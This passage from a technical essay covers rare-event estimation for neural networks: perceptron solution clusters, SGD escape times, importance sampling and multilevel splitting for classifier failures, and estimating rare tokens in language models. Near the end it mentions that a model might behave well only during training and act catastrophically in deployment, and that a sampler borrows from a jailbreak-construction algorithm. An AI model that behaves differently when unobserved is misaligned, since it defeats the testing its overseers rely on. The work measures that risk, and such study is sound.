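After training, the weights are still random and the inputs are still chosen in advance. If training did sample from the posterior, the rate function would describe the share of trained networks that give a badly wrong answer to a particular question, not the share of questions that a single trained network gets badly wrong.

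### Rare clusters of perceptron solutions

A simpler approach is to count the weight vectors that fit the training data perfectly. The standard model for this is the binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron with N inputs and N weights, each equal to 1 or −1. It returns the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. The training data are αN random input patterns, each with a required output. A solution is a weight vector that classifies every pattern correctly. When the required outputs are also random, solutions exist up to about α = 0.833. According to *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026), physicists predicted this value in 1989 and mathematicians proved it only recently.

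A rough count shows why almost all solutions are isolated. Suppose there are 10,001 weights and 4,000 patterns, and the weighted sums of a solution, measured in the direction of the required output, follow the positive half of a bell curve. About 64 patterns then have a sum of exactly 1, the smallest possible. Reversing one weight changes every sum by 2, so each of these 64 patterns has about a one-half chance of being misclassified. The altered vector is still a solution with a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁴, so almost certainly none of the 10,001 possible reversals gives another solution.

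Reversing more weights offers many more combinations but also disturbs the sums more. Gong and Li proved that the disturbance outweighs the extra combinations over a wide range. At every positive density α, all but a vanishing fraction of solutions differ from every other solution in more than δN weights, where δ is a positive constant that depends on α. This had been an open problem for the ordinary perceptron, although other mathematicians had already solved it for a more symmetric version.

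Isolated solutions should be very hard to find, because a search that changes a few weights at a time cannot detect that one is near. Yet several simple algorithms solve the problem quickly at densities up to about 0.7. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) found that the solutions such algorithms reach were not isolated. A random walk from one of them through neighbouring solutions could travel a distance proportional to N.

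To study these solutions, Baldassi and colleagues made the probability of each solution W proportional to 𝒩(W, d)^y, where 𝒩(W, d) is the number of other solutions that differ from W in a fraction d of the weights. This is exponential tilting with log 𝒩(W, d) as the score and y as λ. At y = 0, all solutions are equally likely, which gives the typical, isolated ones. The researchers raised y until the calculated number of reference solutions W no longer grew exponentially with N, then computed the local entropy, log 𝒩(W, d) divided by N.

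They found that dense clusters exist at every density below 0.833. Close to the centre of a cluster, the local entropy is almost as high as it would be if every weight vector were a solution. Above a density of about 0.77 the calculation changes qualitatively, and they suspected that the clusters break apart there. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) presents this as a conjecture, along with the conjecture that learning becomes hard above that density even for good algorithms.

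Baldassi and colleagues used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, but later theorems support much of their picture. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that at low density a rare connected cluster of solutions stretches across almost the whole space of weight vectors, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. Gong and Li's argument also shows that solutions with exponentially many others within distance δN make up an exponentially small fraction of the total.

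Algorithms might still have found some special isolated solutions. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* that an algorithm cannot do so reliably if it is stable, meaning that a slight change in the patterns changes only a vanishing fraction of the weights in its answer. A stable algorithm lands near an isolated solution with a probability of at most about 0.842. If it finds some solution with a probability approaching 1, its chance of finding an isolated one approaches zero. To keep finding isolated solutions, it would need exactly one solution to lie near the old one after each small change in the patterns, and Gong and colleagues show that this cannot happen so reliably. Stability is known for one early algorithm, which works only at densities below 0.005. The result does not cover the faster heuristics that reach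 0.7.

The rare object here is a weight vector. It is rare among all the weight vectors that fit the data, but training commonly produces it. An estimate that treats all of these vectors as equally likely can therefore be exponentially wrong about which networks training produces and how often they fail.

Baldassi and colleagues also studied a version of the model in which a second perceptron, called the teacher, supplies the correct output for every input. They calculated that solutions in dense regions make fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions do, and the errors of solutions found by one simple algorithm closely matched the calculation. They saw similar behaviour in networks with several layers of discrete weights trained on images of handwritten digits.

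### From training error to test error

Large deviations theory also bounds how badly a network that fits its training data can do on new data. If a single network is chosen before the data are drawn and errs on a fraction p of inputs, it classifies all m independent examples correctly with probability (1 − p)^m, or exp(−m ln(1/(1 − p))). The rare event here is drawing a misleading data set, and its probability decays exponentially in m at rate ln(1/(1 − p)).

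Training uses the data to select the network, so the bound has to cover every network that training could have selected. If there are M candidates, the probability that at least one of them has an error rate of p or more and still fits all m examples is at most M(1 − p)^m.

The same reasoning applies to an average loss. Let I_θ(a) be the Cramér rate for network θ's training loss to fall below its true average loss by a. With probability at least 1 − ε, every candidate satisfies m × I_θ(gap) ≤ ln(M/ε), where the gap is the true loss minus the training loss whenever that difference is positive. The bound on the gap is tighter for networks with higher rate functions. If the loss is never negative, this direction of the bound holds even when the loss is heavy-tailed, because it involves only averages of exp(−λ × loss), which cannot exceed 1.

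For the perceptron with a teacher, the bound becomes sharper if we group the candidates by their distance from the teacher. There are about exp(N H(d)) weight vectors that differ from the teacher in a fraction d of the weights, where H(d) = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d). Each has an error rate of p(d) = arccos(1 − 2d)/π. The expected number that fit all αN examples is therefore about

exp(N[H(d) − α ln(1/(1 − p(d)))]).

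For α above 1.448, the bracket is negative at every positive d, so with high probability only the teacher fits the data and a perfect fit guarantees perfect performance. As α increases, the last other solutions to disappear differ from the teacher in about 15% of the weights and give wrong answers on a quarter of inputs. Baldassi and colleagues cite a more exact calculation that puts the threshold at 1.245. The simple bound is too high because rare data sets with enormously many solutions inflate the expected number of solutions.

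Such bounds are of little help with rare failures in large models. A billion weights stored in 16 bits each allow 2 to the power 1.6 × 10¹⁰ different networks. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million by counting candidates, the training set would need about 10¹⁶ independent examples without a failure. Testing one finished model to the same failure rate, with 95% confidence, takes about three million fresh examples without a failure. The rate ln(1/(1 − p)) is roughly p when p is small, so a good fit to the training data is the weakest evidence against the rarest failures.

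The more refined PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln M with the relative entropy of the posterior from the prior, which can be far smaller. Papagiannouli and colleagues suggest that their rate function plays the role of this relative entropy in wide networks. They describe the link as heuristic and derive no explicit bound from it.

### Which minimum gradient descent reaches

Engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which neither posterior sampling nor counting describes. This method computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of data, moves the weights a short way downhill and repeats. If x is the weight vector, f the loss over all the training data and η the step size, each step subtracts η × (∇f(x) + noise) from x. The noise comes from the choice of batch.

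Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, extended the theory of Freidlin and Wentzell to this algorithm. They assume light-tailed noise, whose large values are at least as rare as those of a Gaussian variable. Heavy-tailed noise can behave very differently, because a single step may then carry the weights out of a valley. With light tails, a path x(t) has a probability of about exp(−S/η), as in Varadhan's system sliding downhill under weak noise, but with the step size in place of the noise strength. Time is the number of steps multiplied by η. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each direction, the exponent S, called the action, is

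S = ∫ ‖x′(t) + ∇f(x(t))‖² / (2σ²) dt.

The quasi-potential is the lowest action of any path between two points, over any length of time. For a climb out of a valley, it can be found by rewriting the square in the integral as ‖x′ − ∇f‖² + 4x′·∇f. The last term integrates to four times the rise in loss, so the action is at least 2 × rise/σ². It approaches this minimum when the path climbs straight up the slope, with x′ = ∇f. The most probable escape path is therefore the reverse of the route that noise-free descent would take down from the pass.

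The typical time to escape grows like exp(2 × rise/(ησ²)), where η is the step size. If 2 × rise/σ² is 0.1, a step size of 0.01 gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000 steps, up to a prefactor. Halving the step size increases this to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million steps.

Reaching the best minimum may require several escapes. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on how long this takes on average, and the bounds agree to leading order in the exponent. In the paper's two-dimensional example, a run starts in a middle valley, with the lowest valley on one side and a deep trap on the other. The average time depends on the climb from the bottom of the trap to the pass that leads to the lowest valley, even though a run can reach that valley without entering the trap. If the pass into the trap is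 higher, fewer runs cross it, but those that do stay longer by the same factor, so the two effects cancel in the exponent.

Azizian and colleagues simulated 500 runs at each of several step sizes. The logarithm of the average time to reach the lowest valley grew linearly with 1/η, where η is the step size, and the slope was close to the predicted one. The times fell into two groups, roughly corresponding to runs that went directly to the lowest valley and runs that entered the trap first, so the average is a poor estimate of how long a typical run takes.

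Over a very long time, the algorithm visits every valley. Azizian and colleagues showed in 2024 that the share of time it spends near valley i is proportional to exp(−E_i/η), where the energy E_i depends on how hard it is to move between valleys. With Gaussian noise of constant strength, E_i is 2f_i/σ², with f_i the loss at the bottom, so the lowest valley gets the largest share. If the noise is weaker where the loss is lower, as experiments on deep networks suggest, flat valleys get a larger share, and the valley with the largest share may not be the lowest. They leave estimating these energies in realistic settings as an open problem.

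In this theory the training run is random, so of these approaches it comes closest to addressing how often a training recipe produces a faulty model. But it is hard to apply. The theorems require a smooth loss and noise in every direction of weight space. Batch noise cannot cover every direction when a network has more weights than training examples, because the noise is always a combination of differences between the examples' gradients. Engineers also usually reduce the step size during training, and Azizian and colleagues know of no result on the long-run distribution in that case. Real training also does not last for exponentially long times. Where the loss has no inferior valleys, as some theorems guarantee for certain networks, the energy barrier is zero and escape times do not matter.

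Even if the theory applied perfectly, it would tell us little about very rare failures, because they hardly affect the average loss. Suppose two valleys differ only in a fault that adds 10 to the loss on one input in a million. Their average losses then differ by 10⁻⁵. With constant Gaussian noise, training favours the valley without the fault by a factor of exp(2 × 10⁻⁵/(ησ²)), which is only 1.02 when ησ² is 0.001. The prefactor, which depends partly on how wide each valley is, would matter far more than the fault.

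## Which random input is most likely to make a trained network fail?

After training, a network's weights are fixed, but its input may still be random. Camera noise, for example, may make a classifier mislabel an image that it would otherwise label correctly. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022) use large deviations theory to estimate how often random input makes a particular trained network fail. They draw the input from a Gaussian distribution and count a failure whenever the output is at least γ. Misclassification fits this definition if the output is the highest score of any incorrect class minus the score of the correct class, and γ is zero.

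The method requires a piecewise linear network, which is one whose input space divides into finitely many regions, with the output a linear function of the input in each region. ReLU networks have this property, with or without convolutional layers. So do random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

### The nearest failing input

Distance here is measured from the mean input, in standard deviations. For a Gaussian input with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance of an input x is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). Let r be the distance of the nearest failing input. Bai and colleagues proved that −ln P(failure) divided by r²/2 tends to 1 as γ grows, so the probability is exp(−r²/2) to leading order.

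Within each linear region, the failing inputs form a convex set, which lies on the far side of a flat surface through its nearest point. The probability of landing beyond a flat surface at distance r is the tail of a one-dimensional bell curve, which is less than exp(−r²/2). With K regions, the total failure probability is therefore at most K exp(−r²/2), and ln K stays fixed while r²/2 grows. For the lower bound, Bai and colleagues showed that the probability of the part of the failure set around the nearest point is smaller than exp(−r²/2) only by a factor that shrinks like a power of γ. At a finite distance, neither K nor this factor is negligible. A single flat boundary at r = 5 has a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, while exp(−12.5) is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. In a large network, K can be so big that many distant failure regions are together more probable than the nearest one.

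For a classifier, the threshold γ is fixed at zero, so the natural limit is to weaken the noise rather than raise the threshold. The exponent is the same in both limits. Honnappa, Pasupathy and Jaiswal (2018) proved this exponent for a fixed convex set and shrinking Gaussian noise in *Dominating Points of Gaussian Extremes*. The failing inputs of a ReLU classifier are a finite union of convex sets, so the result can be applied to each one.

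The nearest failing input is also the one an attacker could reach with the smallest perturbation. In an image of 784 pixels, independent noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel has a total length of about 28σ, but its component in any one direction chosen in advance is only about σ. A network may therefore withstand nearly all random noise of length 28σ and still fail under a perturbation of length 5σ in the worst direction.

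### Finding the points and sampling around them

To find the nearest failing input, Bai and colleagues wrote the network as a list of linear constraints. A ReLU unit whose input x lies between known limits l and u (with l negative and u positive) gets a variable z that can only be 0 or 1, and its output y must satisfy

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), y ≤ uz.

These constraints force y = x when z is 1 and y = 0 when z is 0. Minimising the squared distance under such constraints is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The worst-case solving time grows very fast with the number of units, but for small networks with 150 to 200 hidden units, the solver found the first point in less than half a second.

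One point may not be enough, because the failure set can have several parts. The algorithm therefore cuts away the half-space beyond the first point and searches again:

1. Find the nearest failing input a that no earlier cut has removed.
2. Add the constraint (a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − a) < 0, which removes every input beyond the flat surface through a.
3. Repeat until no failing input is left.

The inputs found this way are the dominating points, and they are found in order of increasing distance. The importance sampling proposal is an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each point, all with the original covariance.

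The half-spaces bound the importance weights of failing inputs. With μ = 0 and Σ the identity matrix, a proposal centred at a gives an input x the weight exp(−a·(x − a) − |a|²/2). Beyond the flat surface, a·(x − a) is positive, so the weight is at most exp(−|a|²/2). On the near side, the weight has no upper limit. In a mixture of k Gaussians, a failing input beyond one of the surfaces has at most k times the weight it would have under that surface's Gaussian alone. Every failing input lies beyond at least one surface, so its weight is at most k exp(−r²/2).

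This bound makes the method asymptotically optimal, meaning that ln E[Z²] / ln P tends to 2 as failure becomes rarer, where P is the failure probability and Z is a sample's weight if it fails and zero otherwise. As with the bad-token texts, no proposal can give a higher limit. For plain sampling, Z is 1 or 0, so E[Z²] equals P and the ratio is 1. Under asymptotic optimality, the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows more slowly than any exponential in the rarity of failure. Bai and colleagues proved that in their setting this number grows at most like a power of γ.

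### How well it worked

Bai and colleagues first tested their proposal distribution on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units. They compared it with another form of importance sampling, which draws inputs uniformly from a box known to contain the failures that matter. As they reduced the input variance, the relative error of a single sample rose from about 2.5 to 10 with their proposal and from 5 to 55 with the uniform one. For a random forest trained on the same data, it rose from 2.5 to 5 with their proposal and from 5 to 40 with the uniform one. With 50,000 samples, single-sample errors of 10 and 55 give overall errors of about 4.5% and 25%.

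Plain sampling would have been impractical in much of this range. The network's nearest failing input was at (3.37, 2.61), which is 7.8 standard deviations from the mean when the variance is 0.3. The probability of a random input falling beyond a flat boundary at that distance is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A second toy problem had two separate failure regions, and the algorithm found a dominating point in each. The problem was a weak test of whether both points are needed, because at a variance of 0.3 the exponents r²/2 for the network are 28.9 and 50.7, which makes the nearer region about three billion times more probable to leading order.

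The more realistic experiment used a public data set of telescope images, each described by ten numbers, which a classifier sorts into gamma rays and background. Bai and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, which classified 87% of test images correctly. They then added Gaussian noise to one image that it classified correctly. Even this small network had 217 dominating points, and the random forest had 53. The confidence intervals from 50,000 samples were narrow, but they would be weak evidence on their own because a proposal that misses a failure region can also produce narrow intervals.

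### What happens when a region is missed

Suppose the input is a single standard Gaussian number x and the network fails when |x| is at least 5. The true probability of failure is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, half of it on each side. If we estimate this by sampling from a proposal centred at 5, a sample at 5 has a weight of exp(−12.5), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and a sample at −5 has a weight of exp(37.5), or about 1.9 × 10¹⁶. The weights compensate exactly for how seldom the proposal reaches −5, so the estimate is correct on average. But a sample at or below −5 has a probability of only 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so in practice nobody will ever draw one, and the estimate will be about half the true value.

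| Proposal | Usual estimate | Relative error of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0, unless there are millions of samples | 1,300 |
| Centred at 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Half centred at 5, half at −5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 |

By this measure the one-sided proposal is far worse than plain sampling, but a researcher couldn't tell that from the samples. After 10,000 draws, they would calculate a relative error of 2.4% for an answer that is wrong by a factor of two. The mixture's true relative error after 10,000 draws is 2.4%. It reaches a relative error of 10% with about 570 samples, while plain sampling needs 170 million.

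Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, had already found cases in which tilting towards the most probable way for a rare event to happen fails. As the event becomes rarer, the variance shrinks more slowly than that of plain sampling in some cases, and in others it grows or is infinite. In all the examples, the event can happen in more than one way, and the remedy is to give explicit weight to the less probable ways.

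One of these examples is a sum of m independent terms, each a Gaussian variable with mean 1.5 minus an exponential variable with mean 1. The rare event is an average above 1.5 or below −1.5. The rates are 0.290 for the upper side and 0.704 for the lower, so with 100 terms the lower side contributes about 10⁻¹⁸ of the total probability, to leading order. If the tilt favours the upper side alone, a sample that lands on the lower side has a very large weight. The average squared weight of such samples grows at least as fast as exp(0.86m), while the squared probability being estimated shrinks like exp(−0.58m).

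### Whether the lesser points can be left out

In this example, a proposal that ignores the lower side has an exploding variance but misses almost none of the probability. Bai, Huang and colleagues therefore argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) that variance is the wrong standard. Their one-sided and two-sided estimators gave very similar results with 10,000 samples and up to 100 terms. They also proved that if there are finitely many dominating points, tilting towards the nearest one is enough for an accurate estimate with high probability, as long as the number of samples doesn't grow exponentially with the rarity of the event. If several points tie for nearest, the proposal must include all of them.

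The theorem doesn't justify the proposal centred at 5, because 5 and −5 are equally near. Missing the second region would lower the estimate by only 0.3% if that region began at −6, but by 37% if it began at −5.1. In the limit, any difference in distance makes the farther region negligible, but at a fixed noise level a small difference does not.

The question matters because listing every point soon becomes impossible. Bai and colleagues trained a small network, again with two hidden layers of 20 units, on MNIST's 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Finding the first 100 dominating points for one image took a week, and the true number may be much larger. The estimated failure probability hardly changed as they increased the number of points in the proposal from 1 to 41, and the confidence intervals became slightly wider. The estimates agreed with plain sampling where the noise was strong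 enough for that method to work with ten million images, but there was no independent check for weaker noise.

The solver finds points in order of distance, so stopping early leaves out only points farther away than those already found. But the number of missing points and their combined contribution remain unknown. Bai and colleagues call the older criteria "safer" where finding every point is feasible, and warn that their own may lead to underestimates.

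Even when the proposal covers every dominating point, tilting can be inefficient if there are many inputs. *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Dieker and Lam, 2023) studied a failure that occurs only when all d independent Gaussian inputs exceed a threshold. The only dominating point is the corner of this region, and a proposal centred there lands in the region with probability 2⁻ᵈ. With ten inputs and a threshold of one standard deviation, the failure probability is 10⁻⁸ and the relative error of one sample is about 90. If the region had a flat boundary and the same probability, the relative error would be 2.5 for any number of inputs. Tilting is still asymptotically optimal for any fixed d, but the number of samples needed grows like the rarity parameter to the power d/2. Efficiency therefore depends on the shape of the failure region around each dominating point as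 well as on how far away the point is.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, had earlier avoided the search for dominating points altogether. Multilevel splitting needs only a graded score that measures how close an input comes to failing, such as the highest wrong score minus the correct one. It requires no optimiser and no particular kind of network, and the input can have any distribution from which one can sample. Webb and colleagues mostly drew images uniformly from a small cube around a test image. Their algorithm works as follows:

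1. Draw N inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold that the best tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, using the Metropolis algorithm and rejecting any step that takes the score below the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the failure level, then multiply the surviving fractions.

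In the example with |x| ≥ 5, the natural score is |x|. The thresholds would be about 1.64, 2.58, 3.29, 3.89, 4.42 and 4.89, with a tenth of the samples above each threshold also exceeding the next. About 57% of the samples above 4.89 also exceed 5, so the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.57, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. Samples remain on both sides because x and −x have the same score, so the method works without knowing in advance that failures occur on both.

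The number of network evaluations grows with the number of thresholds, which is proportional to the logarithm of 1/P. Webb and colleagues typically used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per threshold, or ten million evaluations. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ then takes about 70 million evaluations, while plain sampling needs a billion for a relative error of 10%. At 10⁻²⁰, splitting takes about 200 million and plain sampling 10²². The same kind of splitting can also be run on a network's internal activations instead of its inputs.

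Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small collision-detection network with 500 safety properties. Exact verification had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds, while plain sampling with ten billion inputs took three minutes and missed the eight rarest. On larger image classifiers, up to one with about two million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

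They also tracked a network's robustness as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved too, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. A yes-or-no test of robustness to changes of up to 0.1 would have missed this decline.

Splitting can also miss a failure region. If the score rises steadily towards one region but stays low until just before another, the early thresholds discard the inputs that would have led to the second. Even with a single region, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues showed in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* that the thresholds must be consistent with the most likely path to failure, and that splitting is often not asymptotically optimal even when they are. Taking too few random steps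 for the copies to spread out also biases the estimate. Webb and colleagues stop and report zero when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, so a zero does not rule out failures that an attacker could find.

### Larger networks

Later work made these methods faster and their guarantees more useful. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021), Tit, Furon and Rousset turned splitting into a statistical test of whether the failure probability is below a critical level. They ran the test on large networks, and its guarantees hold for a finite number of samples, not only in the limit. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), the same researchers used the network's gradients, which show how to change an input so that the score rises. Webb and colleagues had suggested using gradients to reduce the number of random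 steps.

Gradients can also replace the mixed-integer program. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks, which search for small perturbations that make the network fail, to decide where the proposal should sample. It compares the result with the first-order reliability method, a long-standing tool in structural engineering that finds the nearest failing point and treats the boundary there as flat. The first-order method therefore relies on the same geometry as the theorem of Bai and colleagues.

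An attack is much faster than an exact solver, but it doesn't prove that the point it finds is the nearest, or that no other region is equally near. Tit and Furon acknowledge that their method depends on how well the attack works and can't handle inputs as large as the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. So for large networks, researchers have given up the guarantee that no nearer failure exists and the protection against the error in the |x| ≥ 5 example.

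### Failures that develop over time

A self-driving car's actions change what it sees next, so a crash usually results from a sequence of disturbances and responses rather than from one noisy image. If the disturbances are Gaussian, their whole sequence is one long Gaussian vector, and the nearest failing input is a dominant failure path.

Suppose a simple controller shrinks a car's offset from the centre of its lane by a fifth at each step, while a gust of wind adds a Gaussian push with standard deviation 1. The car leaves the lane at an offset of 9. In the long run the offset has a standard deviation of 1.67, so the chance that the car is out of the lane on a given side at any given step is about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

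The most probable sequence of gusts builds up gradually. The last four pushes are about 1.7, 2.1, 2.6 and 3.2, and the offsets after them are about 4.6, 5.8, 7.2 and 9. The offset follows the controller's normal recovery path in reverse, just as the most probable escape from a valley in gradient descent reverses the way down. The exponent for this path is 14.6. A single gust of 9 from the centre of the lane has an exponent of 40.5, which makes it about 10¹¹ times less probable. An engineer who tested the controller only against single large gusts would badly underestimate the risk.

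When a failure could occur at any moment of a journey, each moment has its own dominating point. Bai and colleagues included such a case in their 2021 paper, a random walk that fails if it crosses a threshold within ten steps. They estimated the probability of failure as 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ using only the nearest path and 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ using all ten, a difference well within the margin of error. One path was enough because a random walk spreads out over time, so its most probable crossing is at the last step. In the lane example, however, every moment after the first few is about equally dangerous. A proposal that pushes the car out of its lane at step 500 of a 1,000-step journey would miss nearly all of the risk, so the mixture should choose the moment of failure at random.

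A simulator of a real vehicle is usually too complicated to write as a list of constraints. One alternative, described by Bai and colleagues, is to run many simulations, train a neural network to recognise the conditions that lead to failure, and then study the region it has learned. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), Arief, Cen and colleagues used a deep neural network to build a proposal distribution for testing autonomous vehicles, and needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They warn that rare failures can lead to serious underestimates of risk that are hard to detect. An earlier method with a proof of correctness gives only an upper bound on the risk, and only under certain conditions. For safety decisions, a bound that is too high may still be better than an estimate that might be too low.

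Small errors in the learned region can change the failure probability considerably. In the first toy problem of Bai and colleagues, the network and the random forest learned the same function from the same 2,601 points. The network's nearest failing input was at (3.37, 2.61) and the forest's at (3.05, 2.65). At an input variance of 0.3, the exponents are 30.2 and 27.2, so to leading order the forest gives a failure probability about 20 times the network's.

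## How likely is a rare token when the prompt is random?

A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, so we can't add Gaussian noise to it or measure the distance to the nearest failing input in standard deviations. Wu and Hilton therefore set up a version of the random-input problem for language models. Prompts come from a specified distribution, the model answers each one with its most probable token, and the task is to estimate the probability that this token is a particular target. The targets in their experiments had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

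The prompts came from eight distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another unconnected English words, and a third fragments of code ending in a colon. A fourth begins with "He screamed:" and continues in random capitals. Within each distribution the tokens are independent of one another, unlike those in prompts people write, so the probability of any prompt is easy to compute.

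Single-token targets are unrealistic too. *Low probability estimation in language models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out that a developer who feared one specific token could block it. Wu and Hilton, who did this work at ARC, give a broader general definition of a rare event, which would cover, for example, a second model judging that the first one's code contains a bug. ARC also suggests that a developer who suspects a model behaves well only during training could choose an artificial prompt distribution wide enough to give some probability to any prompt the model might receive in use. The developer could then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic under that distribution.

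### Tilting the distribution of prompts

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable. Two of Wu and Hilton's four estimators use importance sampling, with proposal distributions that favour prompts on which the target token has a high logit.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling tilts each position in the prompt separately. For every position and every possible token, the gradient of the target's logit gives a linear estimate of how much the logit would change if that token were placed there. Averaging these estimates over many prompts gives the token's score at that position. The token's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by exp(λ × score). Wu and Hilton write 1/T for λ and call T the temperature. They average over prompts from the tilted distribution, which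 depends on the scores, so the algorithm has to find the scores and the distribution together. Since the positions remain independent, a prompt's importance weight is the product, over all positions, of the token's old probability divided by its new one.

This works well if each token changes the target's logit by an amount that depends little on its neighbours. Suppose instead that the target appears only when the last two tokens are the same, and that each is one of 100 equally likely tokens. The probability is 1/100, and 100 pairs contribute equally to it. An independent tilt can make matching pairs more common only by favouring the same few tokens at both positions. If it concentrates on a single token, nearly every sample will contain the same pair, and the usual estimate will be about 1/10,000. This is too low for the same reason that the one-sided proposal underestimated the probability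 of |x| ≥ 5.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling avoids this by tilting the whole prompt jointly. The new probability of a prompt x is proportional to p(x) × exp(λ × the target's logit on x), where p(x) is its original probability, so any combination of tokens that raises the logit becomes more common. The normalising constant is unknown, so Wu and Hilton use a form of the Metropolis algorithm. Each step of its Markov chain works as follows:

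1. Choose a random position in the current prompt.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the token at that position.
3. Draw a replacement token, favouring those that the gradient predicts will raise the logit.
4. Accept or reject the new prompt by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which also corrects for the uneven choice of replacements.

The method for choosing replacements comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for constructing jailbreaks. An attacker needs only one successful prompt, but estimating the probability requires sampling all the kinds of prompt that contribute to it, in the right proportions.

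A sampled prompt's importance weight is the normalising constant multiplied by exp(−λ × logit). The constant is the average of exp(λ × logit) over ordinary prompts. It must also be estimated, and any error in it changes the final answer by the same factor.

### Extrapolating from activations

Both tilts give an estimate of zero if the search never finds a prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton's other two estimators don't need such a prompt. They run the model on ordinary prompts, fit a distribution to some of its internal values, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation.

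Gaussian Logit Difference is the simpler of these estimators. On each prompt it records the target's logit minus the highest logit, which is zero if the target has the highest logit and negative otherwise. It then fits a Gaussian to these differences and uses the area under the curve above zero as the estimate. If the mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is about 10⁻⁹. With a standard deviation of 2.2, it would be about 25 times as large. A small error in fitting the bulk of the distribution can therefore cause a large error in the estimate, even if the tail is Gaussian.

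Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the model's final activation, a list of 512 numbers from which a single matrix computes all the logits. It has five steps:

1. Collect the final activations from n random prompts.
2. Whiten them, which means changing coordinates so that each coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that makes the target the top token, and call its direction d.
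4. Split each activation into a part a along d and a remainder b at right angles to it.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations that produce the target.

The shortest vector is a dominating point in activation space. If the whitened activations were Gaussian, it would be the most probable activation that yields the target, just as the nearest failing input was the most probable failure under Gaussian noise. The logits are linear functions of the final activation, so the activations that yield the target form a convex set, with at most one flat boundary for each competing token. Each target therefore has only one dominating point. The complications that gave Bai and colleagues' small classifier 217 dominating points here affect the distribution of the activations instead of the shape of the failure region.

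Convexity also explains how recombination can help. Every activation that yields the target lies beyond the flat surface through the dominating point, so its part along d must be at least as long as the shortest vector. The remainder must keep every competing token's logit below the target's. Suppose the target has a probability of 10⁻⁹, the two conditions are independent, and each holds on about one prompt in 32,000. Among 65,536 prompts, about two meet each condition and almost certainly none meets both. But recombining the parts from those prompts gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about four yield the target. If the condition along d were as rare as the target itself, almost certainly no sample would meet it and the estimate would be zero. Wu and Hilton tried several directions and chose this one because they wanted the two parts to contribute about equally to the target's rarity.

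For each remainder b, the lengths along d that succeed form an interval, so the program can sort the parts a once and count how many fall inside each interval instead of checking every combination.

QLD's weakness is that it assumes a and b are independent, while whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. In the example, if the prompts with a long enough a never had a suitable b, the true probability would be zero, but QLD's estimate would still be about 10⁻⁹, even with more samples.

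### How the four estimators compared

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with one, two and four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They chose 256 targets at random from the tokens in the required range and allowed about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls for each estimate. With that budget, a target of probability 10⁻⁷ would appear in fewer than one in a hundred estimates made by plain sampling.

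Even the 4.3 billion prompts produce a target token of probability 10⁻⁹ only about four times. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) calculate that the measured probability of such a token has a relative error of about 48%, compared with 5% for a token of probability 10⁻⁷.

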